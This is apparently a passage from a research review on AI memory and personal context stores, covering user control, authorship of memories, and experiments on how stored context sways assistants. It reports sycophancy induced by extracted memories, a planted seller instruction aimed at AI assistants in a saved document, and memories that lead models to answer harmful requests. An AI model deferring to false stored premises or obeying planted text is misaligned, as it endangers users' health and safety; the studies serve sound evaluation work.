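The Mann–Whitney test compares every prototype user with every reader and counts how often the prototype user gave the higher rating, with each tie counted as half. The last column shows that count, U, divided by the number of pairs, so 50 percent would mean no difference. The effects are large. Prototype users were also more willing to share their data, significantly so for ten types of data. For stocks and other investments, 64 percent of prototype users (about 11 of the 17) were willing to share, compared with 18 percent of readers.

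These people might not use a store in practice, for several reasons. The prototype followed a fixed path with no live data, so nothing loaded slowly, failed, or exposed a participant's own bank balance. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, and more than half of the prototype group had a master's or postgraduate degree, compared with under a quarter of the readers. Spending an hour with an interviewer may also make people judge a prototype more generously. Theys and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and want to see whether the attitudes carry over to working systems. They may not, since many people joined Carvalho's pod service but few kept using it.

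The study measured whether people wanted a data store and what they would share. Even if those answers predicted use perfectly, they would not show whether people can control the store. If a smooth demonstration makes people more willing to share data about their investments, it may have helped them understand the benefits, or it may just have made the risks less vivid.

The prototype included a permission manager based on a framework called human-data interaction. This framework requires that people can understand what happens to their data, act on it (for example, by correcting a false inference), and change the terms as circumstances change. Participants liked the simple switches for withdrawing access to a type of data. Most found the advanced settings overwhelming and too complex, even though these contained the features meant to save people work, such as automatically refusing every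 data request made for personalized advertising.

The researchers do not expect most people to use advanced controls regularly. They argue that the controls should exist for when someone is harmed or becomes worried. That is a good reason to build them, but it also makes it harder to fault a user who left them alone because nothing had seemed wrong.

### Finding and removing what an assistant remembers

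People know that they have a document such as a diploma, but they may not know what is in an assistant's memory, or in a context store the assistant can write to, because the assistant adds to it during conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) notes that ChatGPT's help page told users "You're in control" while explaining that ChatGPT might save details without being asked.

In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. One learned during the interview that assistants retain memories. Another had memory switched on and had never checked it. As a group they were experienced with technology, and several worked in software or assistive technology.

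One participant did check, periodically asking each assistant what it knew and correcting the answers, which were "90% right." The errors included jobs at organizations that belonged to the participant's clients. Such a user comes close to having the first two abilities, although an assistant's report of its memories may not match what it has stored.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, observed what people do when they want an AI assistant to forget something. The 15 participants used AI at least weekly and had wanted this before. Each received a fictional scenario based on their own experience and used a test application that already contained 12 memories and eight conversations. The researchers told them to assume they didn't want the information retained and let them decide what to do.

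Only three of the 15 participants found the page for managing memories. Seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation. The application was new to them, so people might do better in a product they use every day. But the participants had just been told there was something to remove, and ordinary users seldom get that prompt.

Participants who deleted something often doubted that it had worked. One removed both the memories and the conversation but wasn't sure whether the assistant could still use them. Another asked the assistant to forget a phone number, then asked for the number as a test. The assistant said it didn't remember, but the number was still visible further up the chat, and the participant concluded, "I don't believe it."

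Such doubts are reasonable, since "delete" means different things in different systems. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions and assistants, a system called Leon marks records as deleted but removes them permanently only after a retention period. Two others keep outdated facts alongside current ones. A history of changes can help undo a mistake, for instance, but a user who corrects an entry needs to know which version the assistant will read.

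ChatGPT's memory summary has also made individual entries harder to see. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the summary had replaced the list of entries in the default view. A summary is quicker to read than a long list, but Dana would need the entries to find one false statement about her doctor.

Some people control an assistant's memory by limiting what they tell it. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) kept certain subjects private and let the assistant remember harmless details that would help with later tasks. This requires no settings page, but the assistant is less useful for whatever they hold back. Delete buttons may make people less careful about what they share. In interviews with users of AI companions for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), some participants assumed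 that the provider kept a copy of everything, while others felt more in control. One remarked on how easy it was to share, "or even overshare."

### Disagreement about what to control

Designers can't simply add the missing control, because people want different controls. In the disability interviews, eight participants discussed a button on each message for choosing whether the assistant should remember it, and four rejected the idea. One said they could not predict when a fact would become relevant. Another thought that controls over what passes between conversations would "probably be overwhelming," but wanted a way to make the assistant forget particular health symptoms.

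Others had different concerns. One wanted the assistant to remember everything, provided that nobody else could get into the account. Another wanted memories to expire when a project ended, and a third would have preferred data to be processed on the device so that none of it went to the company. Taheri and colleagues note that people were already doing much of this work by hand, by keeping separate accounts for business and private life, and that the most technically skilled did the most.

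Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, found similar differences among eight users of AI companions. One wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, and none of the eight argued against being asked. Three talked about inspecting, changing or deleting what it had stored. The researchers distinguish between permission to retain a fact, to use it in a given situation, and to mention it. One participant had asked for something iced to cool down, but the companion kept warning against cold drinks because of an older preference. The participant did not mind the companion keeping that preference, but objected to its overriding a choice made that day.

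Most stores have no setting for how an entry is used, separate from whether it is kept. In some of the companions that *A Life of Its Own* examined, a scoring formula selects which memories the model receives, so a user who agrees to keep an entry has in effect agreed to let the formula determine when it comes up. Users would also find it hard to learn about each use afterward, because an access log does not show whether an entry changed the reply. Announcing every use would spoil something that people enjoy. One companion user was fond of a role-play character that repeated a familiar gesture without mentioning the earlier occasion. A record that users can consult when a reply seems odd would probably suit more of them than a notice of every use.

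These interviews involved 12 and eight people. They establish that the preferences exist and conflict, but not how many users hold each one.

### Better interfaces and standing rules

One could reply that these failures come from poor design. Memory settings are new and often hard to find, and people would manage well enough with clearer screens or with software that handled routine decisions.

Xu and colleagues tested a version of this idea. From 179 incidents that 146 users described, they identified 15 categories of information that people want assistants to forget, including health and finances but also negative self-image and conflicts with friends. In their prototype, Fence, a user picks categories once. A small language model then checks each conversation and keeps matching conversations out of memory, though the user can override the model.

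The same 15 participants tried Fence and the ordinary controls. Twelve rated Fence's behavior easier to understand, and most rated it more usable and trustworthy. The median rating for mental effort fell from 4 to 3 on a nine-point scale. This difference was not statistically significant, but with so few participants, a real reduction could easily have gone undetected. Participants reported how well they understood the system, but the questionnaire did not test their understanding.

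A standing rule also depends on software that applies it correctly. On a benchmark of 1,300 messages, the model inside Fence found 82 percent of the category labels that at least two of three researchers had assigned, and 68 percent of the labels it applied were correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a stronger model, found 94 percent, with about the same share of false alarms. Users can tolerate some false alarms because they can add back what the software wrongly excluded. But even a correct label can lead to the wrong result. One participant pointed out that a fictional character's traumatic past would count as sensitive, although a novelist would want the assistant to remember it.

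Assistants that take actions create many more decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely software practitioners supervised AI agents depended on trust, how risky the task felt, time and fatigue. If professionals tire of supervising an agent, a store owner who must approve every read will tire too. Automated review only partly reduces this burden. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model reviewed 18 actions in a simulated day. It correctly referred to the user all seven actions that went beyond the assigned task, but it also referred three that stayed within it, leaving the user with ten decisions.

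### Letting a model decide

The next step is for software to answer permission requests for the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 people about which data an AI agent should access, and used the answers to design a model that predicts a person's decisions. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose language models on smartphone permissions. They asked 307 people in the United States and Britain to describe in their own words how they felt about sharing personal information, and then to allow or deny requests from familiar apps. They compared the resulting 14,682 decisions with the models' decisions.

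OpenAI's GPT-4o matched users' decisions 66.5 percent of the time on average without the user's description and 70.4 percent with it. The effect varied widely among users, with agreement rising by up to 55 percentage points for some and falling by as much as 33 for others.

Part of the explanation is that people's choices did not match the preferences they had described. Among the ten users for whom personalization backfired most, some had written permissive statements and then refused many requests, some had done the reverse, and others had written balanced statements and made mixed choices. Participants overall allowed 45 percent of the requests that the researchers had classified as unnecessary or unrelated to what the app was doing. These decisions were hypothetical but somewhat resembled real ones. When participants reported having granted a permission on their own phones, they had allowed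 the same access in the study 77 percent of the time.

When the model and the user disagreed about whether to allow access, the researchers showed the user the model's decision and reasons. In 49 percent of 611 such cases, the user then sided with the model. Users did so in 60 percent of the cases where they had originally allowed access and 27 percent of those where they had denied it. They may have changed their minds because the model's reasons included things they had missed, or because fluent reasons are persuasive. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations in their study.

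A cautious setup, in which the model allowed access only when it was fully confident, handled 64 percent of the decisions and never granted access that the user had denied. In 30 percent of the decisions it made, it refused access that the user would have allowed. The study assumed that apps would not write text to trick the model, but a real context store could not rely on that. GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, and a newer one would probably judge better what an app needs. But even a better model cannot follow both what a user wrote and what she chooses when the two conflict.

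A user who delegates permissions to software plausibly still controls her data store if she understands the rule she has set, the software follows it, and she can review and overturn the results. Someone who tells Fence to keep health matters out of memory, and sees a label each time it does so, roughly meets these conditions.

A user has less control when the software works out what she would want, or should want. A model that refuses a request she would have carelessly allowed may serve her better than she would have served herself. But the judgment is the model's, shaped by the people who trained and configured it. It would be odd to credit the software with protecting her from her own choices but treat its decision to grant access as her choice when that access leads to harm. Her later agreement with the model's reasons does not make the choice hers if she might also have been persuaded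 of the opposite.

Permission software also does not solve most of Dana's problem. Suppose an excellent permission manager had controlled access to her store. When she mentioned stopping her blood thinner, the health assistant would have requested her medication notes, and the manager would have correctly granted access, since the notes were relevant and she had approved the assistant. The assistant would have received the false entry along with the rest. To protect her, something would have had to bring that entry to her attention and give her a reason to question it.

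## Who writes the memories and sets the rules

A patient can get a copy of her medical file and keep, share or destroy it, although she wrote almost none of it. Users can likewise control a context store that they mostly didn't write. The claim that the false entry about Dana's doctor is Dana's "own" is strongest if Dana wrote it. Whether she would then also be to blame for it is a separate question.

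### Who can write an entry

The store in the dinner example held four facts, and each could have a different author. The user may have told the assistant that she is vegetarian. The assistant may have inferred the tight budget because she kept asking for cheap recipes. Memory software may have condensed a long conversation about a wedding into the statement that she has fallen out with her sister. The fact about the statin may come from a clinic's letter in her email. All four can look the same in the store, as short statements about the user.

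In practice these sources overlap. Memory software usually relies on a language model, which can easily add an inference when it condenses a conversation. It helps to ask who supplied the information in an entry, who chose the words, and who decided to keep it. A user who types a line into her own notes does all three. The clinic supplied both the information and the words in its letter, and the user only left her inbox connected.

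Text by other people may be better or worse than what the user would have written. A clinic's letter is probably more accurate than a patient's memory of it. But an inbox also contains opinions, sales copy and old mistakes, and a document may include instructions meant for an AI assistant. Users who save a document seldom vouch for everything in it.

Standing instructions can also have different authors. OpenAI distinguishes custom instructions, which users write directly, from memory, which develops across conversations. But memory can contain instructions too, such as "don't bring up Stan again." So the model may receive a rule in the user's own words or as software's paraphrase of an earlier request.

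### What ChatGPT saved

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* provides the most detailed evidence on who writes the memories. It draws on conversation histories donated by 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who obtained them under EU data protection law. Sixty-five of these users had memory entries, 2,050 in total. For each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember," "save" or "note that," and found a request in only 84 cases, or 4 percent. ChatGPT had created the other 96 percent without any request that they could detect.

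*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found nearly the same share in a larger group of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. About 95 percent of 7,051 memory updates followed no detected request. Both studies looked for particular phrases and could have missed a request like "From now on, call me Sam," so the true shares may be somewhat lower. But most updates would still be unrequested unless the studies missed a great many requests.

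In the first study, 28 percent of the entries contained personal data as EU law defines it, such as names or details of a person's economic situation. Seven percent contained data the law specially protects, most often about health. Fifty-two percent described something about the person's mind, usually a wish or goal. One entry recorded that a user felt lonely at times despite having friends and family. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the entries and checked samples by hand. Its labels matched theirs 93 percent of the time on the psychological categories but only 74 percent on personal data, so the 28 percent is a rough figure.

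The study also describes 84 percent of the memories as directly grounded in what users said, but its measurement can't establish that. The figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's history, which included entries ChatGPT had written earlier. When the researchers compared entries only with the user's messages in the same conversation, the overlap was 63 percent. An entry can also repeat a user's words but change their meaning. If Dana had asked, "Has my doctor agreed that I can stop in March?", an entry saying that her doctor had agreed would match her question almost word for word.

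In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77 percent as directly stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logical inferences, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. After one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana," which is a fair guess, but the user had not said so. Another user asked it to change someone's occupation to something more interesting, apparently in a story. ChatGPT saved the new occupation, creative director for a sustainable fashion brand, which the user's message had not mentioned.

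Participants had an average of about three weakly supported or unsupported entries each. Some of these may have been accurate, because the judge could not see files that users had uploaded. But even three doubtful entries matter if one concerns a blood thinner.

For a typical entry, then, the user supplied the information, and ChatGPT chose the words and decided to keep it. This gives the second premise some support, since most of what ChatGPT stored came from the user. But people tell an assistant many things that they would not write down as lasting facts about themselves. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports that ChatGPT's memory turned temporary symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. Someone who complains of headaches during a bad week could end up with an entry about chronic migraines.

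Both studies examined individual entries that ChatGPT saved in response to particular messages. The background system OpenAI introduced in June 2026 also revises memories as time passes, and OpenAI reports that it is better at recalling facts and staying current. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026." This update is helpful if the trip took place, but the user may never have said that it did. A similar revision could turn "can stop the blood thinner in March" into "stopped the blood thinner in March."

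These figures cover provider memory but not custom instructions, which users type themselves. The figures for a context store could be quite different if its owner approves each line, as under *me.md*, but would probably be similar if an assistant can write to it freely.

### What memory software keeps and drops

Many context stores would use separate memory software instead of ChatGPT's. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested six such systems on long conversations between an assistant and 20 invented users. The researchers had planned the conversations, so they knew which facts each system should store and which later statements should change those facts.

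Researchers could inspect the stored entries of five of the systems, and none of the five scored above 62 percent for accuracy. In one test, the assistant sometimes mentioned a false detail that resembled a real one, and the user neither confirmed nor denied it. In the shorter set of conversations, the systems stored between 19 and 55 percent of these details as memories, recording the assistant's remarks as facts about the user.

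Memobase was the most cautious system on this test, but it missed about 85 percent of the facts it should have stored. MemOS found the most facts, 74 percent, and accepted the most false details. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes MemOS, which is a reason to treat the comparison with care, although they reported this weakness. The researchers planted the false details, so ordinary conversations would probably produce fewer such errors.

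Corrections were a bigger problem. When a user's circumstances or preferences changed, the systems updated the memory correctly in only 5 to 62 percent of cases. When they failed, they usually made no update at all and rarely wrote a wrong one. This resembles variant C, in which the software dropped Dana's correction. But many updates failed because the system had never stored the original fact, so it had no outdated version to keep. The results therefore do not measure how often software keeps a mistake and loses the correction, which is the failure that hurt Dana.

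These tests date from 2025, and models have improved a lot since. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026), which includes more recent models, found that they rarely invented memories in normal use but did so more often after hundreds of consecutive updates. A user who feeds years of old conversations into a new store might cause that many updates in a row.

### Imported memories

When a user moves memories from one assistant to another, the new assistant may receive memories that the old one wrote. Anthropic's export prompt covers the user's own instructions and "any context you've learned about me from past conversations." Each line of the answer should give the content of the memory and its date, if there is one. The format has no place for who said it, so a user's statement such as "I'm vegetarian" looks the same as the old assistant's guess about the user's budget.

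The resulting file is best understood as an account of a person that one company's model wrote on request. The model may leave things out or rephrase them, and the prompt has the same model confirm that the list is complete. ChatGPT may reword a passing remark twice, once when saving it and again when writing the list, before Claude rewords it for its own entries.

The user can read the text, delete what is wrong and add what is missing before she pastes it in. If she does this carefully, the file is hers in much the way that a letter drafted by an assistant belongs to the person who corrects and signs it. But the main attraction of an import tool is that it saves work, and a user who pastes 200 lines without reading them has only moved them from one company to another.

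The complete chat histories that Google accepts are better evidence of authorship than a list of memories, because they contain both the user's messages and the old assistant's replies. They are also far longer, so a user is even less likely to check them, and the new provider's software still has to select what matters.

### What companions and assistants record

Some users go further and change the software that writes the memories. *A Life of Its Own* compares what 12 open-source projects record and what limits their behavior. Anyone can read and modify the code of such projects. Four were assistants, and four were AI companions, which present themselves as friends or partners. One was meant for both purposes, and the other three were components for use in other programs.

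The assistant GAIA tells its model to treat the user's statements as evidence about her and to exclude the assistant's own claims, so that guesses are not treated as facts. This is a sensible safeguard, but it is only an instruction to the model. The companion Miru, by contrast, stores the model's impressions of the user and of their relationship. Its instructions suggest that silence may indicate restraint and that a long absence may indicate coldness. While the program runs, its estimate of the user's mood changes as her absence lengthens, so her silence affects how the companion describes her.

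Companions do not always record more interpretation than assistants. N.E.K.O, a companion, keeps a history of the user's corrections, and one of its modes skips stretches of conversation in which the user did not take part. While the user is idle, Sentient, an assistant, merges duplicate records, resolves contradictions and may revise its general picture of her. When she returns, its answers may differ, with no explanation of what changed.

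### Limits in code and limits in prompts

An assistant may record a user's wish and still not respect it. A developer can enforce a limit in code, which blocks the action whatever the model proposes. The developer can also put the limit in a prompt, the written instructions the model reads, but then it holds only when the model follows them. The 12 projects use both methods, sometimes together, and a user cannot tell from the conversation which one applies.

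| System | After the user declines | What makes the refusal count |
|---|---|---|
| N.E.K.O (companion) | The next invitation to play a game comes later | Code |
| Leon (assistant) | Similar suggestions become less frequent | Code, once a model has judged that she declined |
| GAIA (assistant) | The model should not repeat the offer | A prompt |
| Miru (companion) | Her response goes into a record of the relationship | The model's reading of that record |

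With Leon, a hesitant "maybe later" could count as a refusal or not, depending on the model's judgment. In Miru, the same answer could affect the companion's behavior for a long time, and the researchers found no code that would show the user the record. The component dylan-heartbeat, which wakes a companion to contact a silent user, sends a message by default unless its model produces a special marker. Other output normally goes straight to the user's phone.

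Code is more dependable than a prompt, but the rule it enforces is not necessarily the user's. The developers of N.E.K.O chose how long a refusal lasts, and a user who wants no more games needs a setting to turn them off. Prompts can also express wishes that are hard to put into code, such as Dana's instruction to back her decisions, or the instruction that might have protected her: "Always tell me to check with my doctor before I change a medicine." Code could easily block a purchase, but it would struggle to recognize every conversation where the instruction about her doctor applies. For most rules about the content of advice, a user can write what she wants and then depends on the model to follow it.

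### Ten women who built their own companions

The same researchers interviewed 10 women, aged 19 to 37, who had built or modified an AI companion. Nine described it as a romantic partner, and one as a friend and assistant. Some had added memory files to an official app, while others had built systems that connected to several companies' models. Six had no programming experience when they started.

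The model produced much of what these people's systems stored, even though they are the users one would most expect to write both the memories and the rules. One of the six beginners let her companion keep diaries and a list of its wishes, and rarely interfered with what it wrote. Another worked hard to set up an email account so that her companion could write to pen pals without her having to read the letters. She had scheduled when it became active, but she said of its activities, "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment." These women left parts of their stores unread out of respect for what they saw as a partner's privacy.

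They also shared the job of writing the rules. One woman, who did have programming experience, deleted much of her system prompt, the standing instructions that shaped her companion, after the companion strongly suggested that the instructions were too controlling. She kept the right to step in when it made mistakes with tools or memories. Another required her companion to ask before placing a takeout order but otherwise let it act freely. A third relied on an understanding that hers would generally consult her. When it revealed her occupation in a forum post, she had it delete and revise the post.

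One participant set a firmer limit, restricting her companion to reading files, after it had changed files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. The paper says that enforced limits typically followed breakdowns, but this is the only case it recounts in detail of a breakdown leading to one. The pattern is plausible, since a beginner may not know which permissions are dangerous until something breaks, but one incident cannot establish how common it is.

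The researchers conclude that users of self-built companions are taking on governance decisions that a platform would otherwise make. Many of the available controls, they add, are only advisory, like the understanding about consultation, so they want the developers of shared software to supply limits that beginners can enforce, such as a read-only mode or a confirmation before each action. They also want refusals to be stored as settings instead of as requests in a prompt.

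However, users who adapt existing software inherit its defaults, so its developers make many of the decisions. The companies that supply the models also have a good deal of influence. When one participant's companion stopped responding in familiar ways, she suspected that the underlying model had changed but could not be sure. She tried repairing her code and changing her expectations, and eventually put the system aside for a time. Xu and colleagues, who designed a tool for keeping chosen topics out of memory, also doubt that individuals should do this work alone. They call for shared policies on what AI systems should not remember.

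Both parts of the study have limits. The researchers read the code and prompts but did not run the software, so they can describe how each system is set up but not how often its model follows the instructions. They chose the 12 projects because they differed from one another, and commercial products may work differently. The 10 women came from one social media platform, and nobody independently checked their descriptions of their systems. People who want an assistant for email and shopping might be much less willing than these women to leave its records unread.

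### Whose words were in Dana's store

The four variants of Dana's case differ in who wrote the false statement about her doctor and who wrote the instruction to back her decisions.

| Variant | Who supplied the information | Who chose the words | Who decided to keep them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dana, who had misread a letter | Dana | Dana |
| B | The assistant, guessing from her remarks | The assistant | The assistant |
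| C | Dana, who then corrected herself | Memory software | Memory software |
| D | The seller of supplements | The seller | Dana, by saving the whole document |

In variant A, both entries are Dana's own in every sense. The statement is hers even though it is false. She meant the instruction as a general rule, although she may not have been thinking of her medicine when she wrote it.

In variant B, the premise is true only in that the entries are about Dana and sit in a store she holds. She made hopeful remarks and was pleased by agreement, but she did not say that her doctor had approved anything or that she never wanted an argument. Even if she delegated the writing by leaving the memory feature on, she never saw the statement about her doctor, whereas a committee's secretary normally circulates the minutes before they become the official record. If the assistant had asked, "Shall I remember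 that your doctor agreed you can stop in March?", and Dana had said yes, she would have adopted the statement as her own.

Of the two entries in variant C, only the false statement came from Dana, and she withdrew it. She never gave the general instruction, because she had asked for support only in the dispute with her landlord.

In variant D, Dana chose to save the health plan, but she did not write it. Saving it was not a statement that her doctor had agreed, and it was even further from giving the seller's direction to AI assistants as her own. If she had read both lines and kept the document because she liked them, the case would be closer to variant A. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) argues that users should be able to inspect and edit an agent's memory easily, partly so that they can correct wrong inferences. Such access lets Dana adopt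 or reject an entry, but it does not make her the author of entries she never opened.

The premise therefore holds fully in variant A and for part of one entry's history in variant C. In B and D, it holds only in the weak sense that the user possesses the entries. In the ChatGPT data, users rarely typed entries themselves, and even a memory they requested was usually stored in ChatGPT's words. Unless the store recorded who said what, a reader could not tell from an entry's wording where it came from. If Dana in variant B used an import prompt like Anthropic's to move her memories into a context store, the assistant's guess about her doctor would appear as a line in a file she had pasted in herself.

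## How supplied context changes an assistant's answers

When an assistant retrieves the entry about Dana's doctor, the model receives an extra line of text with her question, usually without any indication of who wrote it. The argument's third premise is that such contents, rather than the provider's design, explain the reply. Researchers can test this by giving the same contents to different memory software or models, and by changing only the contents.

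### From stored text to reply

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, it computes how much weight, called attention, to give each earlier token. Retrieved memories therefore share this weight with the user's question, and no separate step checks whether the memories are true.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured attention in assistants with memory and found that, after correcting for length, models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question. The memory software also tended to return entries for questions unrelated to the user's past conversations, although it could have returned none. When a question contained a factual mistake related to the user's profile, GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 81 out of 100 for resisting the mistake. With memory, it scored between 38 and 44. Attention is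 only a rough guide to influence, since a model can attend to a sentence and reject it, but the drop in scores suggests that the memories did affect the answers.

### Instruction or information

Providers train their models to give some sources of text more authority than others. OpenAI publishes its intended ranking in its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions from OpenAI, developers who build on its models, and users can conflict, so each has a level of authority. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the order since September 2025 has been root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nothing in a conversation can override a root rule, while guidelines are defaults that users can change.

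Text that the assistant fetches with a tool has no level of its own in this list. The first version of the rules, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, required models to treat any instructions inside quoted text, attached files and tool outputs "as information rather than instructions to follow." The second version put "untrusted text" below everything else, as the blogger thezvi noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Since October 2025, OpenAI has allowed models to sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if doing so fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

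Context stores make this exception important. If Dana types "back my decisions" into ChatGPT's custom instructions, it is a user instruction, but if she keeps it in a context store, the assistant retrieves it through a tool, and by default it is only information. Whether it deserves more authority depends on what Dana intended. In variant A she wrote the instruction and meant it, while in variant D a supplement seller wrote it. The words are identical, so the model could apply the rule correctly only if the store also identified their author.

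*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the major assistants usually appear to insert provider memory into the system prompt, which also carries the provider's own instructions. A sentence the software inferred about a user may therefore appear close to rules the provider wrote.

Ranking instructions doesn't determine how far a model should believe a statement. "Her doctor has agreed she can stop in March" is not an instruction, but the advice depends on whether it is true. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, which is closer to Dana's problem. These documents describe what OpenAI intends, and the company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so finding out what models actually do with stored text takes experiments.

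### The MIST experiment

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested whether memory software makes models more sycophantic, or more likely to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Their benchmark, MIST, has 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral ones, all adapted from existing tests. For each science question, a language model invented a user with a plausible misconception. One such user believed that adenine in DNA pairs with uracil instead of thymine. For each moral question, the invented user held a view that favored the worse of two actions. The source of the moral questions had excluded controversial norms, so most people would agree on the better action.

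Two copies of a language model then acted out a conversation of up to four turns each, one playing a user who kept asserting the mistake and the other an assistant that politely corrected it. Afterwards, the model being tested answered the original question in one of five conditions: with no context, with the full chat, or with the entries that one of three commercial memory products (Mem0, MemOS or Zep) had extracted from the chat.

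To measure sycophancy, Bensal and colleagues counted only the questions that the model answered correctly with no context. Their formula amounts to:

$$\text{Sycophancy} = \frac{|S|}{|C|}$$

Here C is the set of questions the model answers correctly without context. S is the subset of C where the model switches to the wrong option that the user's mistake favors once it is given context. The vertical bars denote the number of questions in each set.

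Suppose a model answers eight of ten questions correctly on its own. With memories added, three of those eight answers change to the user's wrong option and one changes to a different wrong option. The sycophancy rate is 3/8, or 37.5 percent. Abandonment, a broader measure, counts every answer that changed from right to wrong, so it is 4/8, or 50 percent. Both measures exclude the two questions the model first got wrong.

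The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in percent, were as follows.

| What GPT-5.2 received with the question | Sycophancy, science | Sycophancy, moral | Accuracy, moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 | 1.0 | 94.8 |
| The full chat | 1.1 | 5.7 | 89.7 |
| Entries from Mem0 | 3.5 | 41.2 | 55.7 |
| Entries from MemOS | 2.6 | 34.3 | 62.3 |
| Entries from Zep | 3.7 | 18.1 | 78.6 |

Each moral question had two options, so with Mem0 the model did little better than random guessing. Four other models showed a similar pattern. With Mem0, their sycophancy on moral questions ranged from 40.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 69.8 percent for Kimi K2.5. Memory led to more sycophancy than the full chat in 29 of the 30 combinations of model, memory product and question type. The exception was MiniMax 2.5 on science questions with MemOS.

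The effect on science questions was much smaller in absolute terms. A model that has learned how DNA bases pair can check the user's belief against that fact. On a moral question, it may treat the stored view as a preference to respect, and the experiment cannot distinguish that from simple agreement. The rates also apply only when a stored mistake bears directly on the question, because every chat was about the same point that the model later had to judge. Dana's question about her blood thinner meets that condition, though most questions people ask an assistant do not.

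### What the memory software lost

The conversation did little harm when GPT-5.2 could read all of it, but a great deal when the model read only the entries that memory software had extracted. Bensal and colleagues attribute the harm mainly to extraction, because they say the software keeps the user's claim and discards the assistant's correction.

When the simulated assistant firmly contradicted the user instead of agreeing, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent with Zep and from 43.7 to 31.0 percent with MemOS. With Mem0 it fell only from 43.7 to 42.1 percent, which suggests that Mem0 recorded very little of what the assistant had said.

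Retractions by the user had a much larger effect. When the user accepted the firm assistant's correction and restated the right view, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent, with a similar drop for MemOS. The software could evidently keep a correction if it came from the user. But these users retracted their mistakes within the same short conversation, where the software could process the claim and retraction together. Dana in variant C corrected herself a day later, so the software had to find and update an existing entry, which memory systems often failed to do in Chen and colleagues' tests.

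Shortening the conversation does not seem to be the main problem. Bensal and colleagues replaced the extracted entries with summaries of various lengths. On moral questions, the summaries produced on average 57 percent as much sycophancy as the entries, and their length had no consistent effect. They then built a version of Mem0 that stored a summary of what both speakers had said, at roughly a fifth of the original length. GPT-5.2's sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0 to 12.8 percent, and its score on a separate memory test rose from 73.6 to 75.7 percent. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions reduced sycophancy only to 26.5 percent and lowered the memory score by a point. The summaries cannot yet replace extraction, because nothing updates them as conversations accumulate. Still, the developer of the memory software could make a change like this, while a user who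 only holds the store could not.

In a further test, the researchers separated the text the model received from how the prompt presented it. The table gives GPT-5.2's sycophancy on moral questions, in percent. The figures for extracted entries cover the three memory products together.

| Text | Presented as a chat | Presented as memories |
|---|---|---|
| The full chat | 5.7 | 21.4 |
| Extracted entries | 20.0 | 31.2 |

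On moral questions, where the effect was large, extraction alone raised the rate from 5.7 to 20.0 percent. Presenting the complete chat as a set of memories instead raised it to 21.4 percent, so presentation mattered about as much as extraction. Extraction mattered more on science questions, though all the rates there were below 4 percent. Bensal and colleagues average over several prompts and find a larger effect from extraction on moral questions, a 1.55-fold increase against 1.31-fold for the memory prompt. Calling extraction the main cause still seems a little too strong, but the user usually controls neither step.

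Memories can also correct a model. In another version of the experiment, where the user was right and the assistant agreed, the stored entries corrected between 72 and 87 percent of GPT-5.2's initial errors on moral questions and between 38 and 43 percent of those on science questions. The moral figures are imprecise because GPT-5.2 initially made only about ten errors on those 200 questions. The results suggest that memory pushes a model toward the content of the entry, whether true or false. If Dana's store had recorded that she and her doctor would review the medicine in March, the same software might well have helped protect her.

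### Harmless memories and harmful requests

A data store can lead an assistant to give harmful answers even when everything in the store is true. Intent legitimation occurs when harmless personal context makes a model treat a harmful request as justified. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) gives the example of a user whose stored memories mention hiking. A model that would normally refuse a dangerous request about fire takes it for a question about campfires and provides detailed instructions.

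The PS-Bench benchmark uses ten invented people's conversation histories about everyday subjects such as hobbies, work and plans. Five memory systems stored these histories and retrieved three memories for each request. The requests came from existing safety tests in eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime and hate speech. Each model received the same requests with and without memories. An automatic judge counted a response as harmful if it accepted the request and gave details that could help someone carry it out.

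Without memories, GPT-4o gave harmful responses to 14.5 percent of the requests. With them, the rate was between 24.5 and 29.3 percent, depending on the memory system. The table shows the memory system with the highest rate for each model.

| Model | Without memories | Highest rate with memories | Absolute rise | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 29.3% | 14.8 points | 102% |
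| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 29.7% | 6.5 points | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 24.9% | 13.2 points | 112% |
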